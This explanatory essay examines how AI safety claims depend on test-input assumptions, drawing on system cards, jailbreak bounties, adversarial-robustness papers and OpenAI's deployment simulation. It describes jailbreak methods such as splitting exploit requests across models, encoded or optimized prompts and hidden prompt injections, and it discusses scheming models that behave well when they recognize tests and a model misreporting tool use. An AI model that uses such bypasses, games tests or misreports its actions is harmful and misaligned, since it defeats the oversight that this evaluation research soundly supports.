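# AI safety claims that assume human-written inputs, and how to test them

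## What a safety claim assumes about its inputs

A safety claim about a language model is a statement about how the model behaves, for example that it refuses to help people write malware. Developers support such claims mostly by giving the model a set of test inputs, grading its responses and reporting how often it failed. The result holds for inputs like the ones in the test, but other people tend to omit that condition when they repeat the result. The omission matters because a deployed model receives much besides test questions, including misspelled and encoded messages, text that an attacker found with a search program, and the output of other software.

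Anthropic tested its model Claude Opus 5 on a benchmark of 300 election-related requests that break the company's usage policy, and the model declined all of them. The system card (the test report that a developer publishes with a new model) reports this result only for that benchmark, where every test is a single message. Someone passing the result on would probably leave out that limit and write "Claude Opus 5 refuses harmful election requests". The same card also covers 120 longer conversations, in which a simulated user moves toward a forbidden goal in small steps. The model behaved appropriately throughout in 91% of them.

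Part of that difference comes from a stricter test, since a conversation gives the model several chances to go wrong, but the shortened claim doesn't allow for any difference. Anthropic's other figures contradict an even shorter version, "the model refuses harmful requests". On single harmful messages across 16 policy areas and seven languages, the model gave a harmless response 96.34% of the time when it ran without the instructions that a finished product adds. The election tests also stay close to what a person might type. Anthropic based the 300 requests on patterns in real usage, and in the conversations another Claude model played a user with a persona and tactics specified by policy experts.

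### How a model learns to read, and to refuse

Software splits a text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary before a language model processes it. A token is a short piece of text, such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The model scores every token in the vocabulary on how well it would fit next. The system picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process until the response is complete.

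The prompt is the whole sequence of tokens the model has received when it starts to respond. It contains the user's message and often a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the developer puts first. Those instructions can change a safety result considerably. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that the model gave harmless responses to 94.67% of harmful requests without a system prompt, and to 99.53% with the consumer product's system prompt. The users' requests were the same in both cases, but the failure rate was about eleven times lower with the system prompt.

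Any sequence of tokens is a possible prompt. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) uses small models with a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. That vocabulary allows more than $10^{140}$ thirty-token prompts, and almost none are sentences.

Training covers only a small part of this space. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two main stages. In pre-training, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples, largely from the internet, and an algorithm adjusts the network whenever its predictions are wrong. Most of this material is human-written text, though the web also contains logs, markup and the output of other models. In post-training, developers refine the model with smaller sets of examples and with feedback, including human ratings of its answers. At this stage they increasingly use synthetic data, which algorithms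 generate to mimic real data.

Refusal training belongs to post-training. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) sets out the simplest version. Developers take ordinary prompts with good answers, mix in harmful prompts with refusals as the answers, and train the model to imitate all of them by minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

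Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the answer to imitate, and $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to the next token of that answer. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over the training set $\mathcal{D}$. A prompt outside the set adds nothing to this average, so whether the model refuses it depends on how far the learned behavior generalizes. It often generalizes well. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, when refusals make up about 5% of the training examples, the model often responds safely to about 95% of toxic prompts, though that rate covers only toxic prompts of a certain kind.

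The training sets show what kind of input a safety claim assumes. *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026) describes a set that pairs every harmful query with one of 20 stock refusals, such as "I can't assist with that", and includes two harmless queries for each harmful one. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) produces its harmful prompts with a program that goes from a topic to a subtopic, then to an intention, and finally to a request in the voice of a particular persona. These prompts are meant to resemble what a person would type.

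Test sets often come from the same source as the training data. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) acknowledges that its training set and one of its test sets both draw on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. As a check, the paper reports results on 412 test prompts that shared little phrasing with the training set and used attack strategies absent from it. Performance dropped modestly on these prompts, so the shared source did not explain most of the good result in this case, but nobody could have known that before running the check.

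### Average-case and worst-case claims

An input distribution, written $D$, is a rule that says how likely each possible input is. Wu and Hilton use eight harmless ones. One produces strings of hexadecimal characters. Another produces English words and punctuation at their usual frequencies but in no sensible order, and a third produces "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" and then a run of capital letters and punctuation. Given a distribution, the failure rate of a model is

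$$P_{x \sim D}\,[\,C(M(x)) = 1\,]$$

where $x$ is an input drawn from $D$, $M(x)$ is the model's response, and $C$ equals 1 if the response counts as a failure and 0 if it does not. There is no such thing as the failure rate of a model by itself. The number exists only relative to some $D$.

Benchmarks rarely come with a stated $D$. In practice, it is determined by who or what wrote the prompts, from which instructions, and with which filters. Sometimes this procedure is described in enough detail to infer the distribution. *The Safety Operator* (2026), for example, added 200 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, written by a language model and restricted to direct commands of 12 to 14 words. A refusal rate on those added prompts measures refusal of short, blunt commands. It may well hold for longer or vaguer requests, but checking that requires another test.

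An average-case claim is about how often a system fails on inputs from a stated distribution. A worst-case claim is that $C(M(x)) = 0$ for every $x$ in a set $S$. One failing input in $S$ refutes a worst-case claim, however rare that input is, and a sample without failures establishes the claim only if it covers all of $S$.

The two can come apart badly. Let $A$ be some unusual class of inputs, say requests in Base64, an encoding that turns text into a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. The failure rate under $D$ splits into two parts:

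$$P_D(\text{failure}) = P_D(A)\,P_D(\text{failure} \mid A) + P_D(\text{not } A)\,P_D(\text{failure} \mid \text{not } A)$$

Suppose $D$ produces an encoded request once in a billion draws, and the model fails on every encoded request. These failures add $10^{-9}$ to the failure rate under $D$, which is too little for any realistic test to detect. Now suppose that 1% of the inputs the model receives in deployment are encoded requests. The same model now fails at least 1% of the time. The contribution of $A$ to the failure rate has grown ten-million-fold, although the model hasn't changed. A tiny failure rate under $D$ therefore puts no limit on the failure rate within $A$, because $D$ so rarely produces inputs from $A$.

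Wu and Hilton argue that failures that never show up in training still matter, because a deployed model may process many more inputs than it saw in training and an adversary can pick the rare inputs on purpose. A test reported by Anthropic shows how much an average can differ from a worst case. An automated attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios to get Claude Opus 5, with extended thinking and no extra safeguards, to follow malicious instructions hidden in material it was reading. Across all attempts, 0.56% succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios. The setup favors the attacker, who in real life would seldom get 200 tries at a known target, but the count of 13 scenarios is the relevant figure for anyone who must prevent even a single success.

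An average-case claim is appropriate when the concern is that a model gives clumsy answers to ordinary customers. It can mislead when someone cites it to support a claim about people who are looking for the exceptions, or about inputs that no customer would type.

### Three departures from human-written text

Altered text is a request in which someone has changed the wording, spelling, encoding or split into tokens but kept the meaning, such as "Wh4t is the c4pital of P3ru?" Models sometimes misread such text completely. In *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026), Mistral 7B answered an encoded request for a database attack with a recipe for tomato sauce, which is a comprehension failure rather than a refusal or harmful help.

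An optimized input is one found by a search that scores candidates on how strongly they produce a chosen response. In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran such a search, using as the chosen response a sentence from a school math problem about a girl called Carly who collects starfish. The search found a string that begins "Each and : algebra dinner! absolutely 7 do): shortly".

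Machine-generated text is text that a program or a model produced. An assistant that looks up the weather, for example, may have to base its answer on `{"city": "Lima", "temp_c": 19, "status": "ok"}`. Logs, code and messages from other AI agents also count.

These labels overlap because one describes a change to a request's form, another how someone found an input, and another where a text came from. An encoded file returned by a tool, for example, is both altered and machine-generated. The simulated users' text in Anthropic's election conversations is machine-generated but reads like a person's.

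Optimized inputs can read like ordinary prose. For its cybersecurity tests, Anthropic uses a language model as the attacker and instructs it to imitate a human tester. The attacker can call the target model up to 400 times, learns when a safeguard has blocked it, and can go back to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. This is a search by trial and feedback, but the inputs it finds can be ordinary enough that a filter based on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model, would be unlikely to flag them.

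### Why strange text is more than noise

Unnatural inputs are a bigger worry because a model can understand some text that looks like garbage to a person. If it couldn't, it might respond with nonsense, but it could hardly carry out a harmful request written that way. Duan and colleagues tested how much meaning such text can carry.

The search began with a sentence's words in shuffled order, with stray characters added. It then replaced tokens one at a time, keeping the replacements that made two open models more likely to reproduce the original sentence. The researchers gave the resulting unnatural strings to five other models and asked questions about them in plain English. On short statements about invented companies and people, these models averaged 98% accuracy with the natural text, 80% with the unnatural strings and 54% with the shuffled starting strings. On 100 easy math problems,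 the averages were 88%, 54% and 27%. The gap between the unnatural and shuffled strings suggests that the models did more than pick out familiar words, which should work about as well on either.

In the training experiment, the researchers took LIMA, a set of 1,000 carefully written instructions with answers, and had GPT-4 shorten the instructions because they were too long for the search. They replaced each shortened instruction with an unnatural equivalent and left the answers in normal English. They trained three base models on this version and compared them with the same base models trained on the shortened natural instructions. The comparison used AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which an AI judge picks the better of two responses, so a 50% win rate means the two models did equally well. The models trained on unnatural instructions won 49.78% of comparisons for Llama-3-8B, 47.13% for Gemma-2-9B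 and 52.22% for Llama-3-70B.

These win rates are limited evidence on their own, because a model might learn to behave like an assistant from the answers and ignore the instructions. To test this, the researchers also trained models on the same answers with the instructions either left empty or replaced by random tokens. The overall scores on MixEval, a collection of question-answering tasks, were as follows:

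| Base model | Natural | Unnatural | Empty | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.557 | 0.547 | 0.516 | 0.499 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.605 | 0.605 | 0.582 | 0.526 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.760 | 0.748 | 0.631 | 0.627 |

For the two smaller models, empty instructions worked nearly as well as natural ones, so much of the parity between unnatural and natural instructions probably comes from the answers. The large model is better evidence because it lost about 13 points when the instructions were empty or random, but only about one point when they were unnatural. That difference is hard to explain unless the model was extracting the instructions' content from the unnatural strings.

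The strings are also not entirely unnatural. They still contain many words of the original sentence, and the results were much worse when Duan and colleagues kept those words out of the search. Training on an unnatural version of harder material, the math word problems in GSM8K, did not match training on the natural version. The search also selects strings from which the original can be recovered, so the study is not evidence that an arbitrary jumble means anything to a model.

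Duan and colleagues did not measure refusals, so their results don't show whether refusal carries over to such text as well as comprehension does. They did, however, test base models, which have only been pre-trained. Given eight worked examples in plain English to show the answer format, Mistral-7B solved 38% of the unnatural math problems and 71% of the natural ones, and Llama-3-8B solved 42% and 87%. So models have at least some of the ability to read such text before they are trained to refuse. Pre-training data is vast and varied, while refusal training uses comparatively little data, mostly in plain language. A model may therefore understand requests in forms that its refusal training never covered, and a plain-language benchmark cannot measure how it responds to them.

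## Writing the input assumption into the claim

The first step in checking a safety claim is to rewrite it so that it states its inputs explicitly. This often takes no new research, because the missing condition is in the same document as the headline figure. A complete claim has eight parts, which the table below fills in for a test from Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1. In that test, an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, tried to get the model to produce exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw.

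| Part of the claim | In this test |
|---|---|
| System and version | Claude Fable 5.1 with its safeguards, without help from another model |
| Behavior | Producing a working exploit for a publicly documented flaw |
| Input distribution or set | The testers' requests on a set of sandboxed tasks |
| Selection of inputs | Search by human testers, who revised their requests by hand |
| Attempts | Over 6,500 requests across all tasks |
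| Judge | The testers, then Anthropic's review of the transcripts |
| Budget | About 74 hours |
| Date | Published September 1, 2026 |

The testers got no working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In ten sessions, they split a task into requests that each looked defensive or educational, which Anthropic's policy allows. Four of those sessions produced an exploit, after a less capable model had supplied the critical parts. The claim therefore needs the word "alone", because "testers could not build an exploit with Fable 5.1" would be false. The finding may not be alarming, since Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well without Fable 5.1's help.

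It is easy to leave out of a claim how the test inputs were selected. Testers can sample inputs from real use, write them to be hard, or search for ones that cause failures, and the same failure rate means something different in each case. A 5% failure rate on a sample of real use estimates how often users will see failures. The same rate on prompts written to be hard is mainly useful for comparing models. If the inputs came from a search, the rate depends on how good the search was and how long it ran.

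A claim should include the model's version and the date because results change between releases. Anthropic published a card for Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks after the one for Fable 5.1. Opus 5.5 handled conversations about biological weapons better than its predecessor, but did worse in conversations about tracking and surveillance.

### A refusal rate

The Fable 5.1 card reports "high harmless response rates on single-turn requests" about suicide and self-harm. Someone repeating this might shorten it as follows:

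> Before: Claude Fable 5.1 responds safely to 99.3% of risky messages about suicide and self-harm.
>
> After: In results published on September 1, 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 avoided facilitating harm in 99.30% of its responses to single messages that posed a potential risk of suicide or self-harm. Anthropic chose the messages, which were in seven languages, and set the grading criteria. The model ran without a system prompt or the extra safeguards that Anthropic applies in production.

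A complete version would also give the number of responses per message and explain how the writers came up with the messages.

The input assumption comes from the dataset, which, like the election benchmark, contains only single messages. Anthropic also tested longer conversations on the same subject, again without a system prompt, and found that the model behaved appropriately throughout in only 60% of them, with a margin of error of 14 points. With the consumer product's system prompt, the figure was 94%. The conversations have their own grading criteria, so their length doesn't account for the whole gap between 60% and 99.3%. But a company that built a counseling app on the model without a system prompt because of the 99.3% figure would have made a serious mistake, even though every number in the card is correct.

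The figure also depends on the judge. Across all harmful requests, Fable 5.1 scored somewhat below Opus 5, mostly because of questions about illegal drugs. In one case the model declined to name a dose for injection but then described how to make the injection safer. Anthropic deliberately grades this test strictly, and it marked many responses as failures for their procedural detail even when they discouraged drug use. A judge who considered such advice good public health practice would score the same responses higher.

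### A thousand hours of red-teaming

*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic's launch announcement of June 9, reports that a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, "produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing". A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards.

> Before: Experts attacked Claude Fable 5 for 1,000 hours and could not get past its safeguards.
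>
> After: By June 9, 2026, participants in an external bug bounty had spent over 1,000 hours attacking the classifiers that screen Claude Fable 5's traffic for misuse. None had found a prompt, script or other tool that let a user work with the model as if it had no safeguards.

The input assumption here comes from the search method. The bounty covered only what its participants thought of and had time to try, and a number of hours doesn't describe that coverage well. A fuller claim would include how many people took part, what feedback they received and how many attempts they made. According to the same announcement, the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress toward a universal jailbreak in a brief initial round of testing.

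Three days after the launch, the US government barred foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had gotten the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes the technique as essentially a request to read some code and fix its flaws, which is ordinary text. The statement also repeats that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. That was still true, because the bounty result had never ruled out narrow jailbreaks.

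People disagree about how much the bypass mattered. Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, had seen the Amazon report and said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the government's response "seems way out of line" with its contents. Anthropic restored access on July 1 with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure also has a narrow input distribution, since it covers only one technique.

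The meaning of "universal" varies as well. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that testers spent over 1,700 hours on an earlier system without finding a jailbreak that consistently drew highly detailed answers to all target questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A method that worked on all but one would not have counted. These searches are still useful because they can find universal jailbreaks. According to Anthropic, the bug bounty for its first generation of such classifiers found one.

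Some safeguards also take longer to break than others, so a claim stated in hours needs to name the behavior it covers. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the safety organization FAR.AI, the speaker estimates that jailbreaking a model takes about five hours for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests to the same model. Developers have put more work into protecting against biological misuse. FAR.AI has also stated the budget in dollars. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that its testers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated cost of $14,000. The claim doesn't cover an attacker with $50,000, but readers can see that limit because the budget is stated.

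Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, give a formal reason why failed attacks prove so little. They define the worst case for an input $x$ as

$$\delta^*(x) = \max_{\tilde{x} \in C(x)} d\big(f(x), f(\tilde{x})\big)$$

where $C(x)$ is the set of changed inputs open to the attacker, $f$ is the model and $d$ measures how far its output moves. Any attack gives a lower bound on $\delta^*$, because the worst case is at least as bad as what the attacker achieved. An upper bound requires a proof, known as a certificate. A thousand hours of failed attacks leave the lower bound small and provide no upper bound. Schwinn and colleagues add that automated attacks on language models did worse than human attackers at the time, and often failed even against models with no defenses.

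### Choices inside the test

Some assumptions come from settings that a claim would rarely mention. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) examined how researchers usually test resistance to jailbreaks and found problems with the datasets, attack algorithms and judging.

The common datasets contain only 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and some papers use as few as 40. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%, and that interval applies only to new prompts from the same distribution. The prompts are mostly short, repetitive single messages in English. Beyer and colleagues think this lack of variety helps explain why simple rewording or translation can get past a model's training.

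Researchers ran GCG, a search that swaps tokens to make a chosen response more likely, against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in six configurations. The five with a system prompt differed in details such as the message template and the model's numerical precision. A careful researcher might make any of these choices, yet the attack's success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. Without a system prompt, it fell to 47%. In an experiment on another model, mishandling a single whitespace token reduced the success rate by 28%. Such an error is hard to notice because a broken attack produces the same result as a safe model.

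Many attacks search for inputs that make the model begin its answer with a stock phrase such as "Sure, here", so a model that tends to agree in other words also looks more robust than it is. R2D2, a defense that trains a model against GCG, also held up fairly well against other attacks that used such phrases. It remained vulnerable to an attack that relies less on a fixed target and uses a language model to rewrite the prompt.

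For the judging stage, Beyer and colleagues had two widely used automated judges grade 5,269,564 responses. Success rates differed between the judges by up to 25% for particular attacks and 24% for particular models. Judging errors matter more when an attack is attempted repeatedly. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless responses as harmful, then over 100 independent attempts it will report at least one successful attack 63% of the time, even if the model never fails.

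A faulty judge can make a model look less safe than it is, while a faulty attack makes it look safer. Tests that consider only the model's most likely response also tend to make it look safer than it is, because deployed systems usually pick among several likely continuations and sometimes produce a worse one. For each new attack or defense, Beyer and colleagues recommend checking by hand, on perhaps 100 responses, that the judge still works.

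### A reward model and a feature label

Judges that disagree about unfamiliar responses are also a problem in training, where developers use a reward model's scores for answers to improve another model. The usual evidence for a reward model is its accuracy on pairs of answers. The figures in this example are invented.

> Before: The reward model is 92% accurate.
>
> After: In March 2026, version 2 of the reward model scored 2,000 pairs of answers once each. Four chat models had written the answers to a random sample of ordinary user questions. In 92% of pairs, the reward model gave the higher score to the answer that human raters preferred.

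A reward model's input includes the answer as well as the question, so the input assumption depends on which models wrote the benchmark's answers. Suppose two of the 2,000 pairs contain an answer with invented citations, and the reward model prefers that answer both times. This lowers its accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points, but a model trained on its scores could learn to invent citations in nearly every answer. The reward model would then be wrong about most of what it scores, even though its accuracy on the benchmark would still be 92%. A later section therefore uses exposure, which also counts how often the trained model produces the bad answer.

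Labels on internal features have a similar problem. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a model's activations as a combination of features. A person or another model then labels each feature, often after reading the passages that activate it most strongly. This example is also invented.

> Before: Feature 4102 represents fraud.
>
> After: In June 2026, researchers ran ten million tokens of English web text once through version 3 of the model. They collected the 50 passages that activated feature 4102 most strongly, and an AI judge found that 46 were about fraud.

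The web text limits what the label can cover, and so does the decision to read only the 50 strongest passages. The feature might also respond to harmless tables of payments in software logs, which the web text didn't include. It might stay inactive when someone asks in Base64 for help with fraud. Either would make the short version false without changing the count of 46. The second failure is harder to notice, because reading the passages that activate a feature doesn't show which others should have.

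### From tested inputs to deployed ones

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy in a particular setting. The developer names the unacceptable outcomes and argues that deployment will not lead to them. Part of the argument assumes that results on test inputs will hold for the inputs in deployment. In a good safety case, the developer states this assumption explicitly and treats it as needing its own evidence, which might be a simulation of deployment or a statistical bound on failures too rare to observe.

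Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, work through a case where this step is especially difficult. By scheming they mean that an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. They split the risk into three factors:

$$P(\text{unacceptable outcome}) = P(\text{can scheme}) \times P(\text{will scheme} \mid \text{can}) \times P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{will})$$

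A developer could argue that the middle factor is small because tests would catch a scheming model before deployment. But the model might behave well whenever it recognized a test, so any visible difference between test inputs and real ones could defeat the argument. Balesni and colleagues therefore also describe an argument about the last factor, which assumes that the model does try to cause harm and that control measures stop it. The developer then doesn't need to catch the model in a test, but must show that the control measures work against inputs and tactics nobody has tried. Balesni and colleagues acknowledge that developers could not yet confidently justify many of the assumptions behind these arguments.

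Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a similar structure. It separates severe misalignment that pervades a model's behavior from misalignment that depends on context, which tests could miss if they never produce the right context. It claims that the expected harm from unknown context-dependent misalignment is low, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment did exist. If the second claim is right, safeguards offer some protection even when the tests covered the wrong inputs. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes.

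### When a claim about ordinary use is enough

*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a system that ran on production traffic in shadow mode, recording what it would have flagged without affecting users. It flagged 0.05% of the traffic, compared with 0.38% for an earlier system. Production traffic is the right input distribution for estimating how often the safeguard would interrupt ordinary customers. A worst-case claim would be useless for that purpose, because somebody can always construct a harmless message that triggers the filter.

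Requiring worst-case claims everywhere would also leave developers with almost nothing to report. Anthropic argued during the suspension that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks "would essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but the technical premise is reasonable. Schwinn and colleagues note that finding the exact worst case is computationally intractable in most practical settings, and that certificates have been hard to scale even to large image datasets. They recommend narrower goals that researchers can measure, such as testing one type of harm at a time. Beyer and colleagues concede that small, imperfect tests can detect a large effect, and that they make research affordable for academic groups.

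Developers can also report how serious a failure is. Anthropic's draft scale, published after it restored Fable 5, rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. One example is a jailbreak that gets a model to find the software flaw Log4Shell. It would have been severe in December 2021, under the example's assumption that no other tool could find the flaw then, but it scores zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

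The right scope for a claim depends on who chooses the inputs. A hospital that uses a model to summarize notes written by its staff may need only an average-case claim about those notes. If it later connects the model to an inbox that anyone can write to, the hospital will need a new claim, because outsiders will choose some of the inputs.

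## Comparing test prompts with what deployed models read

An average-case claim carries over from a test to a deployment only if the test inputs resemble the deployment traffic. To check this, an evaluator needs a random sample of that traffic. A sample of complaints or flagged conversations won't do, because it contains too many failures. The simplest comparison is to record the same features for the test set and the sample: the languages, the number of turns, the system prompts, the share of inputs with attachments, and whether a person or a program wrote the text. The evaluator could then see, for example, that every test is a single English message while a third of the real conversations run to ten turns.

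Counts miss differences in wording and subject. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used benchmarks of harmful requests, with 9,089 real queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations. It measures how similar prompts are in their words, giving more weight to distinctive ones, and in their meaning, using a neural network that turns prompts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. Benchmark prompts scored 0.18 against each other on the word measure and 0.19 on the meaning measure, but only about 0.06 against the real queries on both.

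That gap is unsurprising, since people who write harmful-request benchmarks want them to differ from ordinary use. Kaur points out that such a benchmark could be far from ordinary traffic and still close to what attackers send, and knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check. A high similarity score would also be weak evidence, because a model can refuse one request and answer another that is nearly identical in topic and wording. Evaluators want to know how the model behaves on the traffic, and the most direct way to find out is to test it on that traffic.

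### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI does this before releasing a model, with a method it calls deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. **Sample.** The developer draws user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with a model already in use. It keeps each conversation up to and including the chosen message, which makes up the prefix, and deletes the rest.
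2. **Regenerate.** The new model writes the next reply to each prefix, in an environment as close to the real product as the developer can make it.
3. **Audit.** An automated pipeline searches the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody was tracking.
4. **Predict.** The developer adds any new kinds to its list, fixes the AI judge's instructions for each kind, and counts. The share of replies that show a given misbehavior is the forecast of its rate after release.
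5. **Compare.** After release, the developer applies the same instructions to real conversations with the new model. It checks whether its list missed anything important, whether each rate moved in the predicted direction, and how close the predicted rates were.

Let $r_c(X \to Y)$ be the rate of misbehavior $c$ when the new model $X$ answers prefixes from the deployment of the old model $Y$, and let $r_c(X)$ be the rate once people are using $X$. The forecast is

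$$r_c(X) \approx r_c(X \to Y)$$

The method therefore also assumes that the next deployment's input distribution will be close to the last one's. The fifth step tests this assumption, whereas most assumptions about inputs go untested.

Williams and colleagues applied the method to four releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior. Eleven concern content, such as hate or sexual material, and most of the others concern deception, such as lying about what a tool returned. They fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 after the model's release but before they looked at any outcomes. They analyzed the earlier releases retrospectively.

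### How accurate the forecasts were

The first comparison was between the simulation and the hard prompts that OpenAI uses in its system cards, which come from real conversations where a model misbehaved. Among content categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and the hard prompts in 7 of 13 (54%). Three of the hard prompts' six misses were for extremism. Every model scored 0.0% unsafe on those prompts, so they predicted no change, while the real rate changed by factors of 2.5 to 18. Thirteen cases is a small number, and the gap narrows when smaller changes are included, with the simulation correct in 20 of 27 cases and the hard prompts in 16.

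In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 60 combinations of misbehavior category and model release. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so a real rate of 10 in 100,000 would typically be predicted as 15 or 6.7. The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehavior are always much more common than others. GPT-5.4 fabricated facts in about 322 of every 100,000 replies and gave unsafe answers about self-harm in about 4. Copying the previous model's rates would get that ordering mostly right.

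For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted rates more accurately than copying the previous model's rates did in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Developers most need forecasts for these categories, although nobody knows beforehand which ones they will be.

The simulation's largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The previous model's rate of 11 would have been a better guess. Calculator hacking is also the best evidence for the audit step. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that an audit of the simulated deployment would have caught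 it before release. But this is only one fairly common behavior, found in retrospect, so it doesn't show how many others an audit would catch.

A forecast can fail because the inputs changed or because the simulated environment differed from the real one. To separate the two, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 answer prefixes from its own deployment. Any difference between those replies and GPT-5.4's real ones must come from the environment, since the model and the inputs are the same, and any difference from its replies to the old prefixes must come from the inputs. The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5, which suggests that the previous deployment's traffic was a decent substitute for the next one's in these releases.

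OpenAI has since changed its sampling software, which the researchers suspected was the main cause. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a median environment error of 1.2-fold, measured by simulating GPT-5.5 on its own traffic.

### When a model recognizes a test

Balesni and colleagues warned that a scheming model might behave well whenever it recognized a test. This recognition, called evaluation awareness, can make any measured failure rate too low, even when the test contains the right requests.

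Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 by giving complete transcripts to a fresh copy of the model and asking whether each came from real use or a test. The copy labeled 98.9% to 100% of runs from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated deployments. Its reasoning mostly cited obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called `solution.py`. The real conversations it mislabeled came largely from users who were trying out the model's abilities or wanted help with schoolwork.

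A model that can spot a test when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is in one. The researchers therefore also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test. They found such statements in 0.018% of real conversations and in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs in two groups of alignment tests. Reasoning about the oversight process in general, which they call metagaming, appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and in 62% to 76% of runs in the same two groups. On all three measures, results from simulated deployments were within a factor of 2.6 of those from real traffic.

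It is less clear how much this recognition changes behavior. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations seemed largely able to tell tests from real use, with "only modest behavioral effects" so far. Apollo Research was more pessimistic about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, concluding that, given the model's higher evaluation awareness, low rates of misbehavior "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment" (quoted in Transformer, September 2026). The two positions are compatible. A small average effect is reassuring about ordinary mistakes, but it can't rule out a model that behaves well only because it has recognized the test.

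### Making staged tests harder to recognize

Replayed traffic doesn't help with situations that haven't yet occurred in deployment or are too dangerous to wait for, so evaluators have to stage them. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), Souly, Kirk and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tested whether four models would sabotage safety research inside an AI company. They used Petri, a tool in which one model plays the user and makes up the tool results for the model being tested. They added a system prompt and tools closely modeled on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

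The researchers tested the realism of this simulated environment separately from that of the tasks. They took ordinary tasks from their institute's use of Claude Code and reran them in it, then showed models a real and a simulated transcript side by side and asked which was more likely to be a test. The best model was right 62% of the time, and most did worse than chance. The models were much better at recognizing the sabotage tasks as tests, often because the situations were so sensitive.

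Souly and colleagues call the first kind of recognition environment-driven and the second task-driven. Better simulation can reduce environment-driven recognition. They argue that task-driven recognition is less of a problem than it seems, because the same task would arouse the same suspicion in deployment, if such tasks occur there. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, found some support for this. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared real transcripts with each other, it tended to judge that those containing harmful requests were tests.

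None of the four models sabotaged the research, but Claude Opus 4.5 Preview mentioned the possibility of a test in 12.7% of cases without extended reasoning and 17.1% with it. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they might have missed a model that sabotages research only when it is confident nobody will catch it.

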